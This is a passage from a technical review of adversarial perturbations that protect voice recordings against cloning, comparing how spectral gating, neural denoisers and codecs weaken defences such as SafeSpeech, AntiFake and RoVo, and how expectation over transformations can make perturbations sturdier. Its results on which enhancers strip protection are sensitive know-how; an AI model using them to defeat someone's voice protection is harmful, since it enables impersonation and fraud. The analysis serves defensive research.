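Spectral gating is the simpler of the two common approaches. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and calculates the spectrum of each, giving a grid with one cell per frame and frequency. For each frequency, it estimates the noise level, either from a stretch without speech or from the statistics of the whole file, and sets a threshold slightly above that level. It mutes or strongly attenuates the cells below the threshold and keeps the others unchanged. It then smooths the boundaries between kept and muted cells, because isolated kept cells sound like short random tones. Finally, it converts the grid back into a waveform.

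Suppose that in one frequency band the perturbation stays at −50 dB and the gate's threshold is −44 dB. During a vowel at −20 dB, the gate is open and the perturbation passes through with the speech. As with a linear filter, the ratio of speech to perturbation in that band does not change while the gate is open. In a pause, the band contains only the perturbation, so the gate mutes it. The gate also mutes a faint consonant at −47 dB, because it is below the threshold.

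A perturbation with a fixed limit per sample can be as strong in a pause as in a vowel. If a denoiser estimates noise from a pause, it measures the perturbation as noise and sets its gate threshold just above it. A perturbation that follows the masking threshold, like Xu's, is much fainter in pauses and has most of its energy under loud speech, so gating should weaken it less. Even when the gate mutes half the time-frequency cells, more than half of the protection may survive, because a speaker encoder probably gets most of its information from the cells that contain speech.

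### Networks trained to remove noise

A trained denoiser needs no noise estimate from the recording. Its developers take clean speech s, add recorded noise n, and adjust the weights φ of a network f until its output is as close as possible to the clean speech:

min over φ of E | f_φ(s + n) − s |

DEMUCS, originally a network for separating instruments in music, enhances speech directly on the waveform. A stack of convolutional layers condenses the waveform into progressively fewer time steps, each with more features. A recurrent layer carries information across time steps, and a mirrored stack of layers rebuilds the waveform. Links between matching layers carry fine detail past the condensed middle.

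Such a network can remove noise that a gate can't. The classic Wiener filter, a softer version of the gate, multiplies each cell by S/(S + N), where S and N are the expected powers of speech and noise. SafeSpeech's perturbation is 17.8 dB below the speech, so in a typical cell S is about 60 times N, the factor is 0.98, and the filter leaves nearly all the perturbation in place. A network can also use context. Because a vowel's energy lies at multiples of the speaker's pitch, the network can predict much of the vowel's waveform from the surrounding audio and remove what doesn't match, even where the speech is loud.

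A protected recording x + d (speech plus perturbation) has the same form as a denoiser's training example s + n (speech plus noise). The network removes d to the extent that d resembles the noises it was trained on, such as traffic, kitchens and cafés. Unlike d, those noises were not optimised to mislead a speaker encoder, but this difference hardly matters because the network only has to separate noise from speech. It can therefore easily remove a broadband perturbation that sounds like hiss.

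A perturbation shaped like speech is harder to remove. If it slightly shifts the voice's resonances or strengthens some of its harmonics, the result could pass for clean speech by a different person. The network is trained to produce clean speech whoever is talking, so it doesn't learn to reverse such changes.

The network can also damage the voice. Breathiness, hoarseness and weak high-frequency consonants resemble noise, and a network that minimises its average error tends to replace uncertain detail with something typical. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute SafeSpeech's resistance to denoising to this damage, writing that denoisers remove some of the speaker's timbre and phoneme features along with the noise. However, an unprotected recording with ordinary noise would suffer the same loss. This also applies to MP3 compression, about which they make a similar argument.

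VoiceBank+DEMAND, a common training set for speech enhancement that Jin and colleagues also use for their noise tests, pairs clean speech with the same speech mixed with sounds from traffic, the metro, stations and restaurants. A network trained on these pairs learns to remove those sounds. Sang and Liu, whose defence adds recorded background sound, argue that enhancement algorithms preserve noise that suits the setting, such as traffic on a street, but the usual training data suggest otherwise.

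All the denoisers discussed here are general-purpose tools; those built specifically to strip protection can restore cloning far more than ordinary processing usually does.

### SafeSpeech after denoising

Zhang and colleagues put recordings protected with SPEC through spectral gating and through DEMUCS, then fine-tuned a cloning model on the results. The recovered shares again use unprocessed clean speech as the upper reference point:

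| Training recordings | SIM of clones | Similarity recovered | WER (%) | Intelligibility recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.604 | | 24.0 | |
| Protected | 0.204 | | 99.6 | |
| Protected, then spectral gating | 0.233 | 7% | 69.3 | 40% |
| Protected, then DEMUCS | 0.284 | 20% | 57.3 | 56% |

Denoising restored far more intelligibility than any of the simpler operations in the same evaluation. A basic gate lowered WER to 69%, while MP3 compression, filtering, resampling and the others all left it above 91%. Denoising had a smaller effect on the voice. The gate raised SIM by 0.029, well within the 0.055 difference between SPEC's own runs. DEMUCS raised it by 0.080, somewhat more than that difference.

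The mean SIM after DEMUCS is also above Zhang and colleagues' 0.25 threshold, which conflicts with their description of the clones as dissimilar. As with MP3, though, many individual clips may still be below the threshold. They also describe the clones as low quality, which is fair because the recogniser still got more than half the words wrong.

After denoising with DEMUCS, SPEC still protected recordings about as well as AntiFake did without any processing. On the same cloning model, clones made from unprocessed AntiFake recordings had a SIM of 0.254 and a WER of 49.0%.

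SPEC pushes the output towards noise-like sound, which may explain why denoising restored the words more than the voice. If DEMUCS removes most of the hiss from the training recordings, the cloning model can learn to pronounce words again, but the weakened perturbation that remains, or damage from the denoiser, still distorts the voice. The scores are consistent with either cause of this distortion.

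Zhang and colleagues report no clones from denoised clean speech, but this control would probably make little difference to the similarity result. DEMUCS would have restored half of the recoverable similarity only if those clones had a SIM of 0.364, which seems too low because a good denoiser should leave a nearly noiseless audiobook recording almost unchanged. The recovered share of intelligibility would rise from 56% to 75% if those clones had a WER of 43%, which seems too high for the same reason.

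Clean speech is an imperfect control here, however. A denoiser distorts speech most when it has to extract it from noise, so a clean recording would come through better than a noisy one even if the noise had no protective effect. A fairer control would be clean speech with random noise added at the level of the perturbation, then denoised. If clones made from that were as clear as those from clean speech, the remaining 57.3% WER would be mostly due to the surviving perturbation.

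### Where the figure of 42% comes from

Sang and Liu cite the DEMUCS result as evidence that faint perturbations are fragile. They write that denoising reduces SafeSpeech's protection by up to 42%, and give the rise in SIM from 0.204 to 0.284 as the basis. Those two numbers don't produce 42%. The same experiment yields four different percentages, depending on the score and the denominator:

| Change after DEMUCS | Divided by | Result |
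|---|---|---|
| SIM rises by 0.080 | Protected score, 0.204 | 39% |
| SIM rises by 0.080 | Gap between clean and protected, 0.400 | 20% |
| WER falls by 42.3 points | Protected score, 99.6 | 42% |
| WER falls by 42.3 points | Gap between clean and protected, 75.6 | 56% |

The 42% most likely comes from the fall in WER, measured either in percentage points or as a percentage of the protected score. Sang and Liu seem to have reported it for the wrong measure.

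Dividing the rise in SIM by the protected score is also a poor way to express lost protection. The protected score of 0.204 is the similarity that the defence failed to remove, so the result shows how much that remaining similarity grew. If a better defence had brought SIM down to 0.020 and DEMUCS had raised it by the same 0.080, the calculated loss would be 400%. The recovered share avoids this by dividing the rise by the gap in SIM between clean and protected speech.

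### Denoised references and newer cloning systems

Jin and colleagues tested the same pair, SPEC followed by DEMUCS, on zero-shot cloning. They computed the perturbation on BERT-VITS2 with the usual budget of about 0.031, denoised the protected LibriTTS recordings, and gave them as references to the 18 cloning models in their benchmark. None of the 18 was the model used to compute the perturbation, so this was a transfer test, unlike the SafeSpeech tests. For the SPEC runs, they omitted the terms that limit audible noise, which should give the denoiser a somewhat louder signal to detect.

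Jin and colleagues compare clones made from denoised protected references with clones made from clean references, measuring speaker similarity, predicted naturalness and mel-cepstral distortion. DEMUCS slightly reduced the distortion for some models, but the clones remained noticeably worse than those from clean references, and similarity and naturalness stayed lower in most cases. They conclude that simple denoising is generally not enough to get around protection.

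Deficits relative to clean references aren't directly comparable across models, because the models' clean baselines differ. On clean LibriTTS references, Qwen3-TTS and IndexTTS reach a SIM of 0.61 and CosyVoice 0.58, which leaves room for a large drop. StyleTTS2 reaches only 0.23, and the verifier accepts only 39% of its clones as the real speaker, so there is little similarity for a perturbation to remove or a denoiser to restore.

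Jin and colleagues also don't describe the most important control, unprotected references passed through DEMUCS, so their result doesn't separate the effect of the surviving perturbation from the denoiser's own effect on the voice. They ran the denoiser at 16 kHz and then converted the audio back to the rate each cloning model requires. LibriTTS recordings are sampled at 24 kHz, so downsampling to 16 kHz alone removes everything between 8 and 12 kHz. A cloning model that uses those frequencies would produce a duller clone even from an unprotected recording.

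SafeSpeech includes plain Gaussian noise as a baseline for its perturbation, SPEC. The noise's standard deviation equals SPEC's limit per sample, so it is at least as loud as SPEC can be. However, the denoising experiment covers only SPEC. Denoising the recordings with Gaussian noise too would have allowed a fairer comparison.

Their tests with ordinary background noise give some idea of how much the noise left after denoising might matter. With noise 10 dB below the speech, about half of the models pronounced the text almost as accurately as they did from clean references, while the others got worse to varying degrees. The same leftover noise could therefore impair one cloning system but not another.

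### AntiFake after four enhancers

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) report a much less favourable result for protection in *RoVo*. To compare AntiFake with their own defence, they ran AntiFake-protected speech through four enhancers before cloning it. Their own defence held up considerably better. The recordings came from 109 speakers in VCTK, a corpus of English speech, with ten clips of three to five seconds each. They generated 5,045 clones from the protected clips with each cloning system.

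Spectral Masking suppresses some frequencies and keeps others. DeepFilterNet and MP-SENet are both networks. DeepFilterNet predicts filters for the noisy spectrum, while MP-SENet corrects the strength of each frequency and its phase, or position within the wave cycle. Kim and colleagues used two versions of MP-SENet, one trained on the Deep Noise Suppression (DNS) dataset, which covers a wide range of noisy conditions, and the other on Voice Bank, a smaller set based on studio recordings.

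The table gives the percentage of clones that each verifier rejected, with Resemblyzer first and ECAPA-TDNN second. High values mean strong protection. AVC is a voice conversion system.

| Reference recording | SV2TTS | YourTTS | AVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.7 / 22.4 | 0.6 / 7.2 | 1.4 / 26.5 |
| AntiFake | 92.4 / 98.4 | 82.0 / 92.7 | 88.4 / 86.6 |
| AntiFake, Spectral Masking | 69.5 / 86.3 | 49.3 / 75.6 | 69.1 / 67.5 |
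| AntiFake, DeepFilterNet | 16.4 / 65.2 | 53.0 / 76.9 | 26.6 / 61.5 |
| AntiFake, MP-SENet (Voice Bank) | 48.7 / 84.0 | 48.3 / 69.3 | 20.5 / 66.4 |
| AntiFake, MP-SENet (DNS) | 3.0 / 49.1 | 25.0 / 58.3 | 9.0 / 53.6 |

As measured by Resemblyzer, the DNS version of MP-SENet removed almost all of AntiFake's protection against SV2TTS. The verifier rejected 92.4% of the clones before enhancement and 3.0% after. Damage to the voice can't explain much of this result, because so few clones were rejected after enhancement.

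The two versions of MP-SENet come close to a controlled experiment on training data. The DNS version removed more protection with every cloning system and every verifier, even though the Voice Bank version may have learned from some of the same voices, since Voice Bank consists of VCTK speakers. Exposure to many kinds of noise evidently mattered more than exposure to those voices. This supports the idea that a denoiser removes a perturbation because it resembles noises the denoiser was trained on.

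Spectral Masking left more of the protection in place but cleaned up the sound just as well. Kim and colleagues estimated audio quality with NISQA, a network that predicts listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. For the recordings protected against SV2TTS, Spectral Masking raised the rating from 2.26 to 4.14, slightly above the 3.87 reached with the DNS version of MP-SENet. But by Resemblyzer's scores, it recovered only 25% of the lost cloning performance, compared with 97% for MP-SENet. The higher rating for Spectral Masking therefore can't mean that most of the perturbation was gone, which is how Kim and colleagues interpret the higher ratings. The results fit better with a method that removes audible noise from pauses and weak time-frequency cells but leaves the perturbation under loud speech, as a noise gate does.

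In these tests, AntiFake was optimised against only the encoder of the cloning system being tested. Its usual set of four encoders might have made the perturbation more robust. Kim and colleagues also tried a version optimised against three encoders and cloned the voices with Tortoise, whose encoder was not among them. Enhancement with the DNS version of MP-SENet still removed much of the protection, reducing the share of clones rejected by Resemblyzer from 85.4% to 4.5% and by ECAPA-TDNN from 93.3% to 42.9%. (Kim and colleagues give the second drop as 40.4 points, but it is 50.4.)

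### How much the verifier matters

Kim and colleagues also used a third verifier, the commercial service Microsoft Azure. For the same SV2TTS clones after the same enhancer, the three verifiers give completely different accounts of what happened to the protection:

| Verifier | Rejected, unprotected (%) | Rejected, AntiFake (%) | Rejected, AntiFake after MP-SENet (%) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
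| Resemblyzer | 0.7 | 92.4 | 3.0 | 97% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 22.4 | 98.4 | 49.1 | 65% |
| Azure | 68.1 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 13% |

The pattern holds for the other combinations. Across the four enhancers and three cloning systems, the median recovered share is 59% with Resemblyzer, 33% with ECAPA-TDNN and 7% with Azure.

One obvious reason is that Azure is stricter than Resemblyzer. Resemblyzer accepted over 99% of the SV2TTS clones from unprotected speech, so a clone can probably differ noticeably from the speaker's voice and still pass. Azure rejected two thirds of the clones even when the speech was unprotected, so a clone from a slightly damaged reference has little chance of passing, whether the damage comes from the perturbation or the enhancer.

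Scores for clones made from enhanced unprotected speech would show which of the two is responsible, but Kim and colleagues do not report them. Those clones should score at least as well as clones from enhanced AntiFake speech, which puts the true recovered share between 97% and 100% with Resemblyzer, 65% and 100% with ECAPA-TDNN, and 13% and 100% with Azure. The results from all three verifiers could therefore mean either that MP-SENet removed nearly all of AntiFake's effect but made the voice a little less recognisable, or that some of the perturbation remains and only the stricter verifiers detect it.

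The distinction may not matter for someone whose bank uses a strict verifier, since 95.8% of the clones failed either way, but it matters more for a phone call to a relative. Kim and colleagues' listening test covered only their own defence, so it is unknown how AntiFake clones sounded to people after enhancement.

### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as recovery. Jin and colleagues test whether cloning after denoising is as good as cloning from clean speech, and find that it mostly isn't. By that standard, AntiFake also withstood every enhancer, because all 36 rejection rates for enhanced AntiFake speech are still higher than the rate for unprotected speech. Kim and colleagues measure how far protection fell from its starting level, and find that it often fell a long way, which can be true even of recordings that still clone worse than clean speech.

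The scores also differ, because SafeSpeech reports a mean similarity, while Kim and colleagues count clones that fail a threshold. DEMUCS moved SafeSpeech's mean across the 0.25 threshold, so a pass rate could make its 20% recovery look like a collapse of the protection. Comparing the studies on ECAPA-TDNN alone, which all three used, narrows the gap considerably. AntiFake's recovered shares then range from 16% to 65%, and the low end overlaps with SafeSpeech's result.

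The choice of denoiser probably explains less than one might expect. Jin and colleagues used a version of DEMUCS trained on DNS data, as was MP-SENet, the most destructive enhancer in Kim and colleagues' tests. DEMUCS and MP-SENet are still different networks, but a denoiser's effect also depends on the cloning system. With Resemblyzer as the verifier, DeepFilterNet recovered 83% of the loss for SV2TTS but only 36% for YourTTS.

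Once a denoiser moves the speaker embedding in SV2TTS back near its original position, the rest of the system works normally. Many of the newer models in Jin and colleagues' benchmark use tokens or spectral detail from the reference recording, so they may copy leftover noise and denoising artefacts into the clone. Leftover perturbation can also interfere with fine-tuning. The model in the SafeSpeech test trained on about 107 clips from one speaker, and any distortion common to all of them would look like a feature of the voice.

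The defences also work differently. AntiFake pushes the voice towards another speaker, so a denoiser may only need to weaken that push enough for the voice to pass as the original speaker again. SPEC disrupts the surrogate model's whole output, so more of the disruption may remain after partial removal. If so, SPEC would be more robust, but these studies can't establish that because they also differ in denoiser, cloning system and task. Separating these effects would require testing both defences on the same recordings, with the same denoiser and cloning model, plus a set with random noise of equal loudness.

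## Optimising over expected transformations

Defenders computed nearly all the perturbations described so far on the untouched recording and checked only afterwards what survived processing. A defender who expects processing can instead include it in the optimisation. The standard method is expectation over transformations (EOT), which searches for the perturbation with the best average effect over many randomly drawn transformations.

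EOT comes from image recognition. A pattern that makes a classifier mislabel an image often stops working when someone photographs a print of it from a slightly different angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues therefore optimised patterns over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and took 100 photographs while walking around it. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them and a turtle in two. The method worked less well on a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, which was labelled espresso in 59 photographs and baseball in 10.

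### The objective and the algorithm

For a voice recording x, the defender wants

max over d of E_(T∼P) [ D( M( T(x + d) ) ) ], with |d_i| ≤ ε for every sample i.

Here T is a transformation drawn from a probability distribution P, M is the surrogate cloning model, and D measures the damage to the clone, for example the distance between its speaker embedding and the real speaker's. P is the defender's forecast of what will happen to the file. It might assign a 20% chance to no processing, 40% to MP3 compression at a random bitrate between 32 and 128 kbit/s, and 20% each to resampling and a simulated room. P should include the no-processing case because an attacker may obtain the unprocessed file, and the optimisation only accounts for cases in P.

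Nobody can calculate this average exactly, so the defender estimates it by sampling. With a loss L that is low when protection is strong, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw K transformations from P.
2. Apply each one to x + d, run the surrogate on the result and compute the loss.
3. Calculate the gradient of each loss with respect to d, going back through both the surrogate and the transformation, and average the K gradients.
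4. Move d a small distance in the direction that lowers the average loss.
5. Clip any sample of d that exceeds the budget.

As a formula, this is the ordinary update with an average in place of a single gradient:

d ← clip( d − η · sign( (1/K) Σ_k ∇L(T_k(x + d)) ), −ε, ε )

The next optimisation step samples new random transformations. Adding expectation over transformation (EOT) to existing software can require only a small change. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes an open-source library that implements EOT as a wrapper around a classifier. The wrapper averages the classifier's predictions and gradients over a chosen number of random transformations.

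The number of draws matters because the step uses only the sign of the average gradient. Suppose the gradient for one sample of the waveform is +10 under a fifth of the transformations and −1 under the rest. The average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the defender should lower the sample. With one draw per step, the sign is negative in 80% of steps, and the sample drifts up to the limit. With ten draws, the average is positive unless all ten miss the less common transformations, so 89% of steps lower the sample. Optimisers such as Adam, which Xu uses, keep a running average of past gradients, which reduces the problem even with single draws.

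### A two-band example

Suppose a perturbation has two frequency bands with amplitudes a and b, and its total energy a² + b² must equal 1. One unit of amplitude moves the speaker embedding by 1 in the first band and by 2 in the second. Processing deletes the second band with probability 0.8.

The effect is a + 2b if the file stays intact and a if the second band is removed. A defender who ignores processing maximises a + 2b. With fixed energy, the best amplitudes are proportional to the weights, 1 and 2, which gives a = 0.45 and b = 0.89. The effect is then 2.24 on the intact file and 0.45 once the second band is removed.

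EOT maximises the average:

0.2 (a + 2b) + 0.8a = a + 0.4b

The weights are now 1 and 0.4, so a = 0.93 and b = 0.37. The effect is 1.67 when the perturbation is intact and 0.93 after deletion. Compared with the first perturbation, EOT has doubled the surviving effect and reduced the intact effect by 25%. To restore the intact effect to 2.24, the defender has to multiply the amplitude by 2.24 / 1.67 = 1.34, which makes the perturbation about 2.5 dB louder. Without EOT, the perturbation would have to be 6.3 dB louder to reach a surviving effect of 0.93.

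The trade-off depends on how likely the defender thinks deletion is:

| Assumed chance of deletion | a | b | Effect if intact | Effect after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 1.67 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Optimising for a 50% chance of deletion reduces the intact effect by 5% and raises the surviving effect by 58%. Optimising for certain deletion reduces the intact effect by more than half, but the surviving effect is only slightly larger than in the 0.8 row.

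Unlike this one, real perturbations usually have a budget that limits each sample of the waveform rather than the total energy. Strengthening one frequency band still leaves less room for the others, because all frequencies share the same samples.

A more serious problem is that EOT optimises the average effect, while the defender cares whether the clone fails verification. The first perturbation protects the recording 20% of the time, whether the embedding has to move by 0.9 or by 2 for the clone to fail. The EOT perturbation always protects it if the required movement is 0.9, but never if it is 2. A loss that levels off once the clone clearly fails would fit the defender's aim better, because extra damage to clones that already fail would not count.

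*CloneShield* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines the gradients in another way. It computes one perturbation for a group of recordings, then refines it for each. At every step of the first stage, it chooses the weights α_i, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient Σ α_i ∇L_i as short as possible. This avoids steps that help some recordings at the expense of others. The same rule could be applied to transformations instead of recordings. In the two-band example, the gradients are (1, 2) for the intact file and (1, 0) after deletion. The shortest combination is (1, 0), so the rule would put everything in the first band and produce the last row of the table.

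However, optimising over many recordings does not replace optimising over transformations. In preliminary experiments with images, Athalye and colleagues found that perturbations designed to work on any image were not inherently robust to transformation.

A defender can also shift perturbation energy towards the parts of the signal that survive, without sampling any transformations. *MUTE* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a defence against faked talking-head videos, does this with a loss term that penalises perturbation energy where the speech is weak.

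### Gradients through a codec

The third step of the algorithm needs the derivative of the transformation, which is often easy to compute. Filtering, resampling, echoes and volume changes are linear, and added noise doesn't affect the derivative. Backpropagating through a room's reverberation means filtering the gradient with the room's impulse response reversed in time. Median smoothing isn't linear, but its derivative passes each output's gradient to the sample the filter picked.

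Codecs are harder to optimise over because they round coefficients. A small change to a coefficient normally leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero. At the boundary between two rounded values, the output jumps and has no derivative. If the software differentiates the codec exactly as written, nearly every gradient is zero and the perturbation never changes.

The usual remedy is to run the real codec in the forward pass but compute gradients in the backward pass as if rounding left its input unchanged. Researchers call this a straight-through estimate or a backward pass differentiable approximation. It is reasonable on average. In the earlier example with a rounding step of 10, a perturbation of 2 changed the rounded values by an average of 2, which matches a derivative of 1.

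The approximation fails for the parts of the signal that the codec discards. Suppose a codec always deletes the second of the two bands. The correct gradient is (1, 0), which gives a surviving effect of 1. If the defender treats the whole codec as the identity, the gradient is (1, 2), and the optimisation produces the same perturbation as it would if it ignored processing altogether, with a surviving effect of 0.45. Running the real codec at every step makes no difference here because the model in this example is linear, so its gradient doesn't depend on its input. A real cloning model isn't linear, so its gradient does depend on what the codec did to the input, but the approximation still directs part of the budget to frequencies that never reach the model.

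The defender can do better by treating only the rounding as the identity when computing gradients and keeping the true derivative of everything else, including the high-frequency cutoff. For coefficients that round to zero, a derivative of 1 overstates how much of the change gets through, but a derivative of 0 ignores that a somewhat larger change would push the coefficient past half a step and survive. A smooth approximation of the rounding function gives a usable gradient between the two.

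Another option is to replace the transformation with a differentiable stand-in. Athalye and colleagues did this for 3D rendering. For each random pose, they used the renderer to find which point of the object's surface pattern appeared at each pixel. With those coordinates fixed, the picture is Mx + b, which is easy to differentiate. Here x is the surface pattern, M maps it to the pixels and b is the background. They recalculated M and b for every new pose.

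The same idea could work for a codec. The defender would run the real encoder, record which coefficients it kept, and set M to keep those and remove the rest, with b holding the rounding errors. The defender would have to repeat this after every optimisation step, because M and b depend on the perturbation as well as the speech.

Simpler stand-ins add random noise between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, where Δ is the rounding step, or use a neural network trained to imitate the codec. The noise has the same power as ordinary rounding error but doesn't reproduce the removal of weak coefficients. With a network, the optimisation may find a perturbation that survives only because the network imitates some detail of the codec incorrectly. In either case, the defender has to test the finished perturbation with the real codec.

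Neural denoisers and codecs are mostly differentiable already, except for the choice of the nearest codebook entry, where a straight-through estimate is again common. The difficulty is the memory needed to store every intermediate result for the backward pass.

### What each draw costs

Each draw requires its own forward and backward pass through the surrogate, so K draws take about K times as long as one when run one after another. Running them in parallel saves time but multiplies memory use.

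Xu timed several defences without EOT on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, with FreeVC as the target model. Hu and colleagues measured VoiceCloak on an older RTX 3090. The last two columns below show their figures multiplied by 10 and by 40. Athalye and colleagues used a batch size of 40 for 3D objects.

| Defence | Measured time per recording | With 10 draws | With 40 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's method, 80 iterations | 2.0 s | 20 s | 80 s |
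| AntiFake, 1,000 iterations | 43 s | 7 min | 29 min |
| VoiceGuard, 4,500 steps | 57 s | 9 min | 38 min |
| VoiceCloak, 50 iterations | 149 s | 25 min | 99 min |

The projections exclude the time needed to run the transformations, which can be considerable when a real MP3 encoder has to process every new version of the file. A ten-minute podcast cut into 150 short clips would take AntiFake about 18 hours with ten draws, and Xu's method about 50 minutes. EOT would therefore be most practical with a method that needs few iterations.

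VoiceCloak's peak memory use was 9 GiB for one draw. Processing two draws at once would strain a 16 GiB card, but the defender can avoid this by processing them one at a time and adding up the gradients.

Athalye and colleagues saved rendering time by reusing up to 80% of their 40 poses from one step to the next, so each step needed as few as eight new ones. The classifier still had to process all 40 images. A defender could also train a network to produce perturbations, as VSMask does for live speech, and include the random transformations in the training. The network would then need no extra time per recording. This is probably the only practical method for live protection, because SafeSpeech's 10.6 seconds of calculation would become nearly two minutes with ten draws.

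### Evidence from voice protection

Few studies compare the same voice defence with and without EOT. Most robustness studies test finished perturbations. Apart from MP3, *E2E-VGuard* tests changes of speed and pitch, added noise, muted stretches and distortion in this way. *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024), which presents POP, a defence against fine-tuning, also applies five operations in a row, from a change of speed to MP3 compression. Noise reduction lowered the WER of clones trained on POP-protected recordings from 109.6% to 83.4%.

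Ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of a method to measure its contribution, usually test components other than random distortions. Hu and colleagues removed parts of VoiceCloak's loss function one by one, but the optimisation they describe includes no random distortions. Xu's algorithm doesn't include any either.

Enkidu, which computes one reusable noise patch per speaker, is the anti-cloning defence closest to EOT. In the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, its training masks a random 30% of the time frames and shifts the patch by a random offset. The offset keeps the patch from depending on an exact alignment with the cloning system's analysis frames, since trimming or re-recording would disturb that alignment.

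The benefit of masking is less obvious. If every frame is equally likely to be masked, every frame's expected contribution shrinks by 30%, and in a linear model the best perturbation stays the same. Masking can help only because real models aren't linear. It might, for example, discourage patterns that need several particular frames to work together. Neither operation resembles a codec, a room or a denoiser. Jin and colleagues describe a single configuration of Enkidu, with both operations on, so their benchmark can't show how much either contributes.

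VSMask's room filter is closer to real acoustics, but it models one fixed room rather than a distribution of rooms, and its contribution is unknown.

A high survival rate doesn't show that EOT helped, because perturbations can survive without it. Xu, who didn't use EOT, converted protected recordings to mel-spectrograms and back, which discards the waveform's exact phase and re-estimates it. The verifier still rejected 91.2% of the FreeVC clones, compared with 98.8% before the conversion. The same caution applies to *SongBsAb*, which re-recorded protected singing with three loudspeakers and two phones and found a prevention rate of at least 85% for all six combinations. To attribute such a result to any part of the method, researchers need a second run without that part.

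Averaging over models has been tested better than averaging over transformations. AntiFake's combined loss over four speaker encoders uses the same idea as EOT, with random models in place of random processing, and it protected against more cloning systems than a loss over a single encoder did. Xu later optimised a fainter perturbation against three models and got an average rejection rate of 71.5% on ElevenLabs, which was not among them. Averaging evidently can produce a perturbation that works beyond one exact set-up, but it is less clear that this carries over to processing. Once a filter has deleted a frequency band, the perturbation in that band can't affect any encoder, whereas a perturbation that one encoder ignores may still affect another.

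Watermarking, a related field, routinely uses random transformations in training. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) describes AudioSeal, which adds an inaudible mark that a detector can find. Its training includes filters, changes of speed and volume, echoes, two kinds of noise, smoothing, MP3, AAC and the neural codec EnCodec. Training through codecs is therefore practical, but watermarking is an easier problem because the developers train the detector together with the mark. The detector can learn to recognise whatever a codec leaves of the mark, whereas a defender against cloning can't retrain the attacker's model to be misled by what remains of a perturbation.

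EOT seems to help only a little against tools built to remove protection. Fan and colleagues found that raising the number of draws from 1 to 15 gave defenders little benefit.

### Transformations left out of training

EOT gives no guarantee outside the distribution P, as Athalye and colleagues point out. The two-band example shows that it can even weaken protection there. Suppose the defender has planned for losing the second band, but the file goes through a process that deletes the first. The perturbation optimised without considering processing keeps an effect of 2 × 0.89 = 1.79, while the EOT perturbation keeps 2 × 0.37 = 0.74, less than half as much.

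Something similar could easily happen with real recordings. Training only with low-pass filters would tend to move the perturbation to low frequencies. That should also help against resampling to a low rate, which removes high frequencies too. But a phone's loudspeaker reproduces little below a few hundred hertz, so the perturbation might survive playback less well than one computed without EOT. How much of the gain carries over to a new transformation depends on whether it destroys the same parts of the signal as the training transformations.

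The physical turtle is evidence that an approximate distribution can be good enough. Athalye and colleagues modelled the printer's colour errors, the lighting and the camera only crudely, by drawing random brightness, colour and noise values from wide ranges, and the turtle still worked in very different light. It's hard to say how dependable this is, because they printed only two objects and the success rates were quite different. They also compared the patterned objects with plain ones, so even these results don't directly measure what EOT added over ordinary optimisation.

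Adding more transformations to P tends to require a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues report that an image needs a smaller perturbation to withstand rotation of up to 30 degrees than to withstand rotation, shifts and rescaling together. The increase also depends on the operation, as the WaveGuard tests on speech recognisers showed. No perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every value with a random one. The AAC encoder's noise substitution does roughly this to whole frequency bands, so sampling it more often in training only teaches the defender to avoid those bands.

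AudioSeal's band-pass filter keeps 300 to 8,000 Hz in training but only 500 to 5,000 Hz in evaluation, so the system is tested on a harsher filter than it was trained on. This checks whether training extends to a new setting of a familiar operation, but not to a new kind of operation. A stronger test would leave out each family of transformations in turn, for example by training on codecs and filters and testing on re-recorded speech.

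For voice protection, such a test would need a version of the defence without EOT, several runs of each version and clean speech put through the same processing. SafeSpeech's similarity scores varied enough between runs to hide a modest gain or create the appearance of one. The two perturbations should also be equally loud. In the two-band example, raising the EOT perturbation by the 2.5 dB needed to restore the intact effect increases its surviving effect to 1.24. Comparing this with the quieter original perturbation's 0.45 would suggest that EOT multiplied the surviving effect by 2.8, but at equal loudness the factor is 2.1.

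## Other designs meant to survive processing

A defender can also try to make a perturbation durable by changing what it consists of. Most defences add a faint signal that has little in common with speech, so a denoiser can separate it and a codec can discard it. Some newer designs alter the voice itself or its harmonics. Others repeat one pattern through every recording, or add noise that listeners are meant to hear. Nearly all the results below come from the designers' own tests.

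### Perturbing speech inside a codec

RoVo, by Kim and colleagues, alters an encoded version of the recording instead of adding a perturbation directly to the waveform. It encodes the recording with the neural codec from the speech generator Bark, shifts the resulting vectors, and decodes them back into sound. Without the shift, the decoded speech has a predicted quality of 4.53 out of 5 and a speaker similarity of 0.96 to the original, so encoding and decoding alone degrade the speech only slightly.

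The optimisation first moves the recording's speaker embedding towards another person's until the two are within a set distance, then makes the change smaller. (As printed, the update step increases the distance to the other speaker, presumably because of a sign error.) The algorithm measures the size of the change on the codec's vectors, not on the audio, so a small value doesn't guarantee that the change is inaudible.

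The decoder has learned to produce speech, so shifted vectors should come out as a different voice and not as the same voice with hiss. A denoiser trained to recover clean speech has little reason to undo that. The table gives the percentage of clones that Resemblyzer and ECAPA-TDNN rejected, in that order:

| Reference recording | SV2TTS | YourTTS | AVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.7 / 22.4 | 0.6 / 7.2 | 1.4 / 26.5 |
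| RoVo | 84.9 / 89.2 | 70.7 / 86.3 | 82.8 / 79.2 |
| RoVo, Spectral Masking | 57.3 / 77.1 | 66.3 / 85.5 | 90.0 / 83.9 |
| RoVo, DeepFilterNet | 58.2 / 79.8 | 96.3 / 84.1 | 84.4 / 79.0 |
| RoVo, MP-SENet (Voice Bank) | 64.7 / 81.5 | 60.7 / 84.1 | 84.6 / 81.3 |
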